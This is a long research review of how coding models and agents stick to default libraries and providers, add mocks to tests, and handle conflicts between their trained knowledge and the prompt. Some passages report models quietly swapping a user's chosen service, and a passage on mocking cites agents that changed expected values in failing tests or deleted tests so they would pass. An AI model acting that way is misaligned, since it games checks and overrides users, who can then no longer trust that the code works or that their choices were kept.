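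To see how common this was, they collected 30 scenarios, such as translation, payment processing and cloud hosting, with 145 specific requirements and at least five services for each scenario. GPT-4o wrote a short program for each combination of requirement and service, and they queried it again to check that the program used the right service. They then deleted lines to create bugs or inserted useless loops. The resulting 17,014 prompts cover six tasks: writing new code, debugging existing code, translating it into Java, adding unit tests, adding a feature and removing dead code.

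When writing new code, the models mostly used a few providers. In the speech-recognition tasks, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google. Zhang and colleagues measure this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. The median was 0.80. Comparisons between scenarios are unreliable because the index also depends on how many providers are counted. For example, a model that uses three providers 18, 1 and 1 times scores 0.57 if those are the only ones, but 0.87 if other models in the experiment used seven more.

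When the prompt contained code, the models replaced the service in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest, 1.4%. Most replacements came in debugging and translation, where models often rewrite the whole program. When a model rewrites a program, it has to choose the service again, and its trained habits can affect that choice. The rate was only 0.3% for adding tests or features, which leaves the existing code mostly unchanged.

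Some of the 11,582 cases do not reflect habits. In one published example, GPT-4o was supposed to remove a useless loop from an image-compression program and also removed a call to Google's image-analysis service. The program used that call only to get a score for the picture's dominant colour, which it then used as the compression quality. This makes no sense, so removing the call was arguably an improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the programs in their prompts ran, so other replacements may also have been repairs.

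Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the distribution of replacements and the distribution of services the same models chose for new code. The two should match if defaults caused the replacements. Two other results do fit that explanation, since Google was the most frequent replacement, at 14.9%, and the models removed Microsoft's services most often. However, many replacements were simple Python libraries that took the place of a paid service, which suggests that the models were often simplifying the program.

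Users may not notice these changes, in which case they cannot correct them. In a small study with 50 participants, 87% of votes accepted answers that had replaced the service.

### Instructions to keep the service

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether instructions prevent the replacements. They added a sentence to the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message, and reran 200 of the prompts that contained code. They aimed for half of these to have already triggered a replacement, so the starting rate is far above 2.0%. The averages below come from their results for the seven models.

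| System prompt | Answers that replaced the service, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 25–39% |
| Think step by step | 27% | 18–35% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 44% | 36–51% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 20% | 14–30% |
| Make sure to use the named service | 10% | 3–15% |

Naming the service prevented two thirds of the replacements, twice as many as a general ban. Averaged over all prompts, it cut the odds of a replacement by a factor of about four. The effect on a single prompt was probably larger, because the average mixes prompts where the model almost always replaced the service with others where it almost never did. The imaginary correction in the first section changed the odds by a factor of 200.

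The baseline may also be too low. Three instructions with little in common (to answer objectively, to avoid stereotypes and to answer quickly) all raised the average to between 41% and 44%. Each may have encouraged rewriting, but a difference between the original run and the later ones is a simpler explanation. If the true baseline was above 40%, the instructions to keep the service worked better than the table shows.

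These instructions came before the model had made any mistake, so they test whether it follows a rule, not whether it follows a correction. A correction would also have to compete with the rejected code in the context.

### What current coding agents choose

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen newer ones, including GPT-5.4, on 20 tasks that could be done with any of several cloud providers' services. Ten of the models come from companies that sell such services or have close ties to a company that does. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, were controls. For each of the ten, the researchers measured how often it used its own provider's services and subtracted how often the controls used them.

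Six of the ten models showed a significant excess when answering a single prompt, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest at 18.8 percentage points. When seven of the models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file repository, all of them had an excess, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose to 39.2 points. Listing the alternatives in the prompt helped some models but not others. It cut the agentic excess of Amazon's Nova Pro from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

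Early choices also seemed to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google made up 90.3% of its choices in four later files with unrelated jobs, such as translation or storing records. However, a strong preference for Google would produce the same figure even if the first file had no influence. The Qwen 3.6 Plus results are more suggestive. It chose its own provider, Alibaba, in only 4.5% of first files, but in those runs Alibaba made up 77.8% of the later choices. Still, 4.5% of its 200 runs is about nine, and some of the 20 tasks may favour Alibaba throughout.

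The variety of libraries that agents use in existing projects probably comes more from the projects than from the agents. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by five coding agents and found imports of 3,988 distinct external libraries. They contrast this with the narrow choices in the earlier experiments. But the changes came from 1,832 projects, most of which had already settled on their libraries, and only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency. The libraries that agents most often added to Python projects included Requests, NumPy and pandas.

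Sometimes the default is to use no library. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real repositories without naming any tool. Custom code was the most common choice and appeared in 12 of 20 categories. When asked to add feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, the agent wrote its own system instead of recommending a commercial one. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the share of custom code reached 21.4% for Anthropic's Fable, up from 11% two model generations earlier. The leading choice also depended on the project's other technology in 13 of 20 categories. Amplifying (2026), the firm behind both studies, sells such measurements to makers of developer tools and has an interest in showing that agents' choices matter.

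### Habits of style

Models also have defaults for comments, naming, error handling and formatting. Twist and colleagues did not measure these, but they list data structures, typing styles and programming paradigms as the next preferences to study. Style corrections should be harder to maintain than library corrections, because a single import usually settles the library for a whole file, while every new function is another chance to add an unwanted comment. If a model had an independent 97% chance of following a no-comments rule in each function, a file of 30 functions would be free of comments only about 40% of the time. As with repeated calls, the functions are not independent, so lapses would probably cluster.

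Some measured habits fall between style and design, such as importing NumPy for a simple calculation or rewriting a whole program to fix a bug. Rewriting the whole program may matter more for corrections, because it lets the model remake choices that the user had already settled.

### Where the defaults come from

Frequency in the training data explains why the favoured libraries are old, but it does not explain every preference. Twist and colleagues point out that Python gained the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of public code should have produced a more balanced mix of languages. They suspect that model developers favour Python when they assemble the training data or in post-training, when they tune a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Zhang and colleagues compare cloud providers' market shares with how often they appear in the models'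 programs. Microsoft's Azure has 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of programs, while Amazon, with 32%, appeared in more than 30%. Market share is a poor stand-in for the amount of Python code, though, because many of Microsoft's customers work in C#.

None of these experiments compares a model before and after post-training, which would be the direct test. Catal and colleagues make no claim about causes, but their results are evidence against the simple explanation that a company's data pushes all its models the same way. In single answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favoured Google, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used it less often than the controls did.

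Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, has little effect on its default choices. In a choice between two tokens, temperature divides the log-odds, so an alternative with a 1% chance at temperature 1 would have about a 4.5% chance at 1.5. A higher setting can therefore make a rare choice more likely but cannot make it the favourite. Twist and colleagues' results were consistent with this when they varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5. GPT-4o mini's choice of language became slightly more varied, and Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the trading platform in Python every time at all four settings. By contrast, a written list of options in the context changed the outcome at once.

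### Reasons to keep the default

A popular library has readable documentation and plenty of examples, and other programmers are likely to know it. Twist and colleagues add that familiar choices tend to produce code that runs and fits in with existing systems. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that developers also consider how well models write code for a technology when choosing it. The GitChameleon results partly support this, since models did worst on features newly added to a library. A user who moves a model from pandas to Polars may get a faster program but more mistakes.

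The studies of which libraries and languages models choose do not show how much using a requested library instead of the default affects whether the code works. Twist and colleagues counted imports and languages without testing the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the programs ran. A fair test would have the same model write the same program twice, once with its default library and once with the one the user asked for, and run both against the same tests.

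## Mocked tests in the commits of coding agents

When an agent writes a test for code that uses a database, it can run a real database or replace it with a mock. Either test can pass, so this choice, like the choice between Flask and FastAPI, rarely causes an error that would make the agent reconsider. But a mock can hide errors in the code being tested.

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

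def deactivate(db, user_id):
    db.execute("UPDATE users SET active = 0 WHERE user_id = ?", (user_id,))

def test_deactivate():
    db = Mock()                        # accepts any call
    deactivate(db, 7)
    db.execute.assert_called_once()    # passes
```

If the column in the real table is `id` and not `user_id`, the test still passes, because the mock accepts any call with any arguments. A real SQLite database would reject the statement with the error "no such column: user_id". Mocks hide outdated library calls in the same way. A test that replaces PyTorch with a mock can pass even though the code still calls `torch.lstsq`, and the agent never gets the kind of error message that helped models so much on GitChameleon.

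Mocking is good practice when the real component is slow, costs money or cannot produce the situation under test on demand. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong et al., 2026) describes a program that charges a card and tries again if the bank's server times out. A tester can't make a real bank time out, but can set up a mock that times out on the first call and accepts the second. The paper's test also counts the calls. A faulty version of the program contacts the bank a third time after the payment has gone through, and only the count reveals this, because the faulty version returns the same result as the correct one.

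### Counting mocks in 1.2 million commits

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how often coding agents add mocks in real projects. They selected 2,168 GitHub projects in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript that contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. These projects received about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025.

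A commit counted as an agent's if its author or co-author field contained an agent's name, which gave 48,563 agent commits. A hand check of 500 found no errors. A commit counted as a test commit if it added or changed a file whose name or folder follows the usual conventions for tests. It also counted as a mock commit if the new lines in those files contained a name with "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy" in it, or one of Python's patching functions. At least one such name had to be absent from the lines the commit deleted, so that editing an existing mock did not count. A hand check of 100 mock commits found that 94 were classified correctly.

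These checks measure precision, the share of detected cases that are real, but not how many cases the searches missed. Commits that agents wrote without leaving their names count as human, so if agents do mock more, the measured gap is smaller than the true one. The check on mocks also reveals little about agents, because they made only 9% of all mock commits and a sample of 100 probably included about nine of theirs. A word search can't distinguish a stand-in from sample data with a name like `FAKE_STATIONS`, which appears in one of the published examples.

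| | All commits | Test commits | Test commits that add mocks | Share of test commits | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 48,563 | 11,035 (23%) | 3,934 | 36% | 8% |
| Others | 1,206,315 | 158,326 (13%) | 40,966 | 26% | 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 36% as the share of all commits by coding agents that added mocks, but that share is 8% (3,934 of 48,563). The 36% is the share of the 11,035 test commits. So when agents worked on tests, the odds that they added a mock were about 1.6 times those for other commits.

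### How much of the gap comes from the projects

Projects differ in how much they use agents and how much they mock. In projects created in 2025, agents added mocks in 34% of test commits and non-agents in 29%, according to Hora and Robbes's published counts. That gap is half as wide as in the full data, so part of the full gap probably reflects the age of the projects.

Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors within the same project. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. The gap was wider in JavaScript and TypeScript (35% against 22%) than in Python (36% against 30%). In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% for agents and 24% for others, and the effect size was practically zero. The typical project in this group had only five agent test commits,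 too few for a reliable rate.

Agents could add mocks in more of their commits without using more mocks per test. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects and compared new tests of the same length within the same project. The odds that a test created a mock were 0.85 times as high when an agent had taken part, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.19, so they detected no difference. Pull requests with agents were larger, with a median of 93 changed lines against 52. Among pull requests of equal size, those with agents added new tests more often and modified existing ones less often. If that also holds in Python and JavaScript, agents would add mocks in more of their commits because they write more new tests.

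The two results are hard to compare directly. Milanese and colleagues left out mocks that a test class declares once for all its tests, a common pattern in Java. Their interval may also be too narrow, because their statistical model could not account for differences between pull requests. Comparisons across projects need care too. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all projects, pull requests with and without agents changed tests about equally often (60% and 59%), but within the same project and at equal size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times higher with an agent.

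### Fewer kinds of test double

Programmers distinguish several kinds of stand-in, or test double. A dummy is passed in but never used, a stub returns fixed values, a spy records how the code calls it, a mock in the narrow sense checks those calls against expectations, and a fake is a simplified but working version, such as an in-memory database. A fake would have caught the wrong column name in the example if it used the project's real table definitions.

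Hora and Robbes looked for each kind of test double in the 496 projects where agents had added at least one mock. Agents used names containing "mock" in 95% of these projects, "spy" in 33% and "fake" in 32%. For other contributors, the figures were 91%, 51% and 57%. The researchers conclude that agents use a narrower range of test doubles.

This conclusion depends on how stand-ins are named, and programmers often call any of them a mock. A stub named `mockUser` counts as a mock, so agents may use fewer names for stand-ins, not fewer kinds. Other contributors also had more chances to use each word at least once. In the projects with fewer agent commits, the median was one agent commit with mocks, compared with twelve by others.

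### What the commits leave out

A commit records the resulting code but not the request behind it. The developer may have asked for the mocks, accepted them without comment, or objected and given up. The counts also don't show whether the mocks were excessive, because that depends on whether the real component would have been practical in each test. Hora and Robbes leave that question to future work. They quote the programmer Kent Beck's complaint that a model sometimes uses a mock where the real object would work, but that is one person's experience.

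Some projects want mocks. The instruction file of Home Assistant, a home-automation program, tells Copilot to mock external services and use realistic data. Agents added mocks there in 61 of 87 test commits (70%), one of the highest rates that Hora and Robbes report. Counting mocks alone would make this look like a strong habit, but the agents may have been following instructions.

### Why agents might mock more

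Public code contains many mocks, and models learn from it. Other contributors added mocks in a quarter of the test commits in these projects. Agents' rates were similar in Python (37%) and in JavaScript and TypeScript (35%), and Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor all fell between 34% and 37%, as one might expect if they had learned the habit from much the same code. Imitation would explain why agents use mocks, but not why they use them more than people do. In an early study cited by Hora and Robbes, GPT-4o decided what to mock in one project, Apache Dubbo, and chose mocks more often than the developers had. The model only had to make the decision, so a missing database is unlikely to explain the difference.

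Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, a form of training that can reward a model when its code passes tests. A mock makes a pass more likely whatever the real component does. The evidence is indirect. Milanese and colleagues cite reports of agents that changed the expected values in failing tests or deleted the tests. Their own figures do not concern mocks. They found that 0.79% of the tests modified with an agent's help lost every check they had contained, against 0.49% of other modified tests. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and the researchers draw no conclusion from them. New tests written with an agent were less likely to lack a check than other new tests (6.4% against 10.6%).

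Ning and colleagues' benchmark comes closer because it includes agents that can run a test until it passes. They removed the mocks from 165 test suites for open-source projects and had models restore them. DeepSeek-v4-pro produced passing Java tests in 44% of cases when it answered once, and in 71% to 89% of cases as an agent that could run the tests, depending on the agent software.

The agents passed more often, but their mocks were no closer to the originals. Ning and colleagues used the F1 score, which is 100 for an exact match, to compare the restored checks on how the code calls its mocks with those in the reference tests. In Java, the agents averaged 62, the same as six models that each answered once. In Python, the agents averaged 45 and the models 72. The comparison is rough because all the agents used DeepSeek, some ran out of time, and a check that differs from the reference may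 still be valid. The benchmark also required the models to write mocks, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen to. As with library defaults, no study compared the same model before and after this training.

Hora and Robbes suggest, without measuring it, that mocks may also be easier to write. A real database needs tables, sample rows and often a running server, while a mock needs only a few lines in the test. Writing a good mock is harder than that implies. In the Java tasks, models answering once scored 78 for choosing which components to replace but only 62 for specifying how the replacements should behave. But a test can still pass when the mock behaves wrongly, and the agent may check only that the test passes.

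Agents do not isolate their tests from everything. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched Python test files for code that can make results unpredictable, such as opening files, using the network or waiting for a fixed time. They found 0.41 such patterns per file in agents' tests and 0.30 in people's. Shorter files tend to have lower counts, and some of the patterns counted are harmless, but agents that mocked whatever they could would probably have scored lower than people.

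Finally, agents may use mocks because the real service is missing where they work. Agents often run in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and networks. Ning and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which they removed the real components and cut off the network, so mocks were the only option. If missing services were the main cause in ordinary projects, Copilot's agent, which works on a temporary machine on GitHub's servers, should mock much more than Claude Code, which usually runs on the developer's own computer. The rates were 36% for Copilot's agent and 34% for Claude Code. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the two agents worked on different projects and a developer's computer may not have the database either.

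### Instructions not to mock

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in 2025 or 2026 in which they told coding agents not to mock and then counted the mocks. Studies of instruction files have measured compliance with other rules. Ning and colleagues mention the test generator MocklessTester, but it avoids mocks by design, so its results cannot show whether an agent obeys a user's instruction not to mock.

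The closest evidence on whether agents obey a rule against mocking comes from a single project. The CLAUDE.md file of browser-use, a tool that lets models operate a web browser, contains the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" and exempts only the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits that added mocks there. Three mocked the language model, which the rule allows, and two seem to have broken the rule. Hora and Robbes do not report how many test commits agents made in that project, how often agents mocked before the rule existed, or whether the rule was already in the file when agents made the two commits, so the case gives no compliance rate.

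After an agent is given a rule against mocks, a short run of test commits without them could be due to chance. If agents add mocks in 36% of test commits and the rule has no effect, five test commits in a row will contain no mocks about 11% of the time, assuming the commits are independent.

An experiment would need a project with a working database, so that the agent can follow a rule against mocking and still finish the task. It could compare runs with no rule, with the rule from the start, and with a correction after the first mock. To score the results, stop the database and run each test again, since a test that still passes never used it. Searching for words like "mock" would be less reliable, because an agent told not to mock could write a class called `InMemoryUsers` that does the same job.

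## Experiments on factual questions, and what happens inside the model

An agent that mocks a database may do so from habit or because no database is running. Factual questions remove most of that ambiguity, because a model that has just read a false statement about Poland's capital has no test to pass and no missing server to work around. Most research on context-memory conflicts uses such questions.

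In the standard experiment, a researcher asks a model a question, such as "What is the capital of Poland?", and records its answer. The researcher then asks again, this time putting a contradicting statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question. If the model still answers Warsaw, the answer came from its weights, and if it answers London, the answer came from the context.

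### Crude and fluent contradictions

Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in ordinary passages with another name. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example in which the fashion designer Mary Quant, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model write fluent passages supporting a false answer. One of these passages names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France and cites the French government's website.

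*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time with the swapped names, but switched to the new answer about 96% of the time with the fluent passages. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, since a passage with a swapped name still describes the original person.

The two studies also used different models and questions, so a comparison within one model is better evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, and the share of answers taken from the context rose in all 31 of their models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Fluency may not be the only cause, because a longer passage usually repeats its claim. When they just wrote the false sentence twice, every Pythia model they tried, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters,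 gave the false answer 85% to 97% of the time.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

A count of answers doesn't show how far a statement moved the model when the answer stayed the same. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore compare whole probability distributions. Their persuasion score, ψ, measures how much a context c changes the answers to a question q:

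> ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer after that context, and p(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the contexts in the experiment. The susceptibility score, χ, belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, each weighted by its probability p(c):

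> χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Suppose a question asks for the capital of an invented country, and half of the contexts name town A and half name town B. The model has no other information, so it answers with the named town with 90% probability and the other town with 10%. Averaged over the contexts, each town has a probability of 50%, so each context has a persuasion score of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The susceptibility is also 0.37, and the maximum for two equally likely answers is 0.69.

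When the question is about France and the contexts name either Paris or Rome, the model answers Rome with 1% probability after the true statement and 5% after the false one. The persuasion scores are 0.009 and 0.006, and the susceptibility is about 0.007, roughly fifty times lower than for the invented country. Yet the false statement multiplied the odds of Rome by about five. A low susceptibility score can therefore mean that the prior is strong, even if the statement had a real effect. The scores also have no direction, so a statement that pushed the model away from the answer it states would count as persuasive. The shift in log-odds is more useful for predicting whether a correction works.

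### Familiar facts and larger models

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six Pythia models and 122 kinds of fact, such as official languages. For each kind, they used 50 real names and 50 that GPT-4 had made up. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 kinds of fact with open questions and for 61 with yes-no questions. The gap generally widened with model size, and the smallest model showed none.

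More exposure in training was also weakly correlated with lower susceptibility (−0.23). Pairs of names and answers that often appeared together in the training data were rarely very susceptible, while the susceptibility of rare pairs varied. Adding emphasis by starting a statement with "Definitely" made it more persuasive for most yes-no questions but for few open ones, and choosing a library call is closer to an open question.

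Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between a model's size and its share of such answers. This is partly because small models know fewer facts. With no false statement in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. The frequency of a country's name predicted answers from memory in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Post-training raised the share of answers from memory by 21 percentage points in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 and lowered it by 13 in Alibaba's Qwen3. Size and familiarity are therefore rough guides to how a particular model will respond.

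Library functions change over time, unlike capital cities. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments that compared stable facts with facts that change over time or depend on a point of view. Context influenced the models' answers less on the changeable facts, and whether a fact was changeable predicted resistance to context better than its popularity did. If that held for code, outdated calls would be hard to correct because libraries keep changing.

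However, the measure may exaggerate the effect because it derives from the persuasion score. Moving an answer from 1% to 90% scores far higher than moving it from 50% to 90%, so a fact the model was already unsure of tends to look harder to shift. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether a fact's changeability matters, using the number of edits to its subject's Wikidata entry, and found no effect. But the questions were mostly about films and books, whose facts rarely change, and the edits could be to any part of an entry.

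### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

Most of these experiments ask a model to give up a correct answer for a false one, which it arguably should not do. Kortukov and colleagues instead collected questions that a model answered wrongly on its own, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. This is closer to what happens when a user corrects an outdated function call.

Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, but their other answers weren't always correct. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer in 77% of cases on average and a different wrong one in 21%. The questions also favour the documents, because a model may have learned its wrong answers only weakly. It has probably learned a deprecated call that was correct for years more strongly.

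The few failures were more common when the wrong answer also appeared in the document. In one example, a model had named Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and it kept that answer after being given a document that listed Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Such a document is also harder to read, so Kortukov and colleagues tested the effect of the wrong answer separately by adding the model's own wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text".

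| Questions | Llama2-7B keeps its wrong answer | With that answer added as unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 7.3% |

On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the odds of keeping the wrong answer rose about 34-fold. Some of that increase may be ordinary distraction, since a model can copy any plausible name in the prompt. Corrections to code usually have the same problem because they name the rejected call.

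### Newer models in three situations

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, divided into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the simplest test, he put one false sentence before the question. In another, he placed the model's own answer in the conversation as its previous reply, told it that a new source disagreed, and asked again. Finally, on 100 questions, he instructed the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

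| Model | False sentence alone | After its own earlier answer | Same, for the best-known third | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 71% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 72% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 43% | 71% |

With the false sentence alone, four of the five models gave up their own answer almost every time, even for well-known facts. Together with the results on real documents, this shows that training does not generally override context. Models usually follow a short, clear statement placed right before the question.

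Jeripity Venkata calls the three situations regimes and argues that a different factor matters most in each. These are the quality of the document when it appears alone, how well the model learned the fact when its own answer is also present, and the instruction when the prompt says which source to trust. The study tested the second and third claims, while the first relies on earlier work by Longpre, Xie and their colleagues.

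The conversation test is the closest to correcting a model in a chat, because the rejected answer stays in the context as the model's own words. In this test, GPT-5.5 accepted the false answer for 95% of the least-known facts and 71% of the best-known. (The paper's discussion of safety gives the 95% figure for well-known facts, but its results table does not support that.) When a single message told the model what it had answered, GPT-5.5 accepted the false answer 98% of the time. The lower rate in the conversation test could come from the model seeing its answer in its own turn, or from the words "new source disagrees", which only that test included.

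Without help, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence replaced a guess and there was no real conflict. When a single-message prompt mentioned its earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. DeepSeek's low figure in the conversation test also needs a caveat, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer and only about a fifth kept its original one.

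Instructions had the largest effect. All five models gave the document's false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, the three closed models mostly ignored the document, but Llama and DeepSeek often still followed it. A correction might therefore work better if it also specifies which source to follow, for instance that the project's documentation overrides anything the model remembers. The study did not test code, and it scored only one reply, immediately after the instruction.

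### How the two answers reach the output

The two answers take different routes through the network. These models are transformers, which build up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, layer by layer. Each layer adds two contributions:

> vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has many heads, and each head gives the earlier tokens weights that determine what it passes on. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of answers that depart from the supplied documents, calls heads that tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to copying heads. The feed-forward block processes one token's vector at a time and has no access to the rest of the context, but earlier research found that it can store facts. The word "London" in a false statement can therefore reach the end of the prompt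 only through attention, while "Warsaw" can come from the model's trained weights.

To find out what a part of the model does, researchers ablate it, or knock it out. They set its output to zero, run the model again on the same prompt, and compare the answer's probability before and after. If removing a head makes "London" less probable, that head was supporting the answer in the context.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used this method on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Removing feed-forward blocks in the early layers had a large effect on the answer, and removing late ones had little or no effect. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, attention in the middle and late layers mattered most. They concluded that the early feed-forward blocks add information about the words in the prompt and that later attention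 collects it.

They then blocked attention from the last token to particular words. The last token first picked up what the question asked for (a capital), then which country it concerned, and then a city. When GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer, hiding the false city made that answer more probable, as expected, but hiding the country's name in the false sentence made it less probable. The false sentence had thus also helped the model recall the true answer, because it mentioned the country again. If code works the same way, a correction that names the old function may help the model recall the old way of calling it.

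Jin and colleagues used the term "memory heads" for the late attention heads that support the remembered answer, and "context heads" for those that support the answer in the prompt. The conflict arises when the model adds up their outputs. In eight models, pruning context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 50% to 94%, and pruning memory heads raised the share of answers from context from 50% to 89%.

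Another of their experiments resembles a project full of old calls. The prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the same capital, and GPT-2 XL chose the true one, which agreed with its memory, 97.6% of the time. It copied the answer from the true statement instead of recalling it from the country's name. Similarly, a model that has learned `torch.lstsq` and sees it in the current file can copy it without having to recall it.

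Studies agree less about what the feed-forward blocks do in a conflict. Jeripity Venkata summarises *ReDeEP* as finding two causes of answers that contradict a document: copying heads fail to retain what they attended to, and feed-forward blocks add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the context. But Jin and colleagues found that removing late feed-forward blocks barely affected the answer. Augenstein reports that removing most feed-forward neurons in the layers studied did not significantly change predictions, which also casts doubt on the idea that most knowledge is stored there. The studies used different tasks and models, so the stored knowledge that feed-forward blocks add may matter in some cases and not in others.

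### Heads that switch roles

The division into memory heads and context heads turned out to be unstable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared two versions of the same conflict in Gemma-2B, a small Google model. One version stated the false capital in a single sentence, and the other supported it with a fluent passage. The researchers removed heads one at a time and recorded how the probability of the false answer changed. These are the four heads whose removal increased that probability most in the short version.

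| Head removed (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| 15, 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
| 9, 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| 13, 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

All four heads suppressed the false answer when the prompt was short, but the last two promoted it when the prompt included the passage. The facts, question and weights were the same, so the heads' roles must depend on the input. Each head operates on the output of earlier layers, which a longer prompt changes.

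The effects of removing heads aren't additive either. With the fluent passage, Gemma gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Removing the most useful head raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it only to 14%. Removing a head changes the input to every later layer, so a head chosen for its effect on the intact model may behave differently once others are gone. Some remedies for code models intervene inside the network to suppress stored knowledge, and these results are a reason to test them on more than one kind of prompt.

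### Two versions in the weights

Models learn both old and new calls from public code, so correcting a model may also require resolving an intra-memory conflict, meaning a conflict between things it learned in training. *Where Knowledge Collides* traces such conflicts in GPT-2 XL and three other models of up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of them a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, such as the university they attended. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another on a version without the contradictions.

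To see where the conflict appears, they used the logit lens, which converts a layer's vector into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, both copies became more certain at the same pace until layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy without contradictions became almost certain of one answer, while the other became less certain. The other models showed the same pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens on context-memory conflicts and also found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

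The researchers then copied the output of one attention layer from the consistent model into the contradictory one. With the best layer for each model, this switched the answer to the other version in 21% to 67% of conflicts about invented people, but in only 14% to 43% of conflicts about real-world facts. They also looked for attention heads that mattered in at least half of the conflicts, since such heads might form a general mechanism for resolving conflicts. Intervening on those heads changed only 3% to 29% of the answers about real-world facts.

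They tentatively conclude that separate parts of the network retrieve each version and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. They did not examine the feed-forward layers closely, and conflicts added by extra training may differ from those that arise naturally. Still, this account fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models mostly completed outdated code with outdated calls and current code with current ones. It also suggests that correcting a model is easier when it knows both forms, because the correction only has to strengthen one of them.

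### From one answer to a whole program

Factual tests probably overstate resistance to corrections in one respect and understate it in several others. They probably overstate it when they use absurd corrections, such as London being the capital of Poland, because a correction saying that a library has removed a function is plausible and usually true. Results with real documents suggest that models accept most corrections of this plausible kind the first time.

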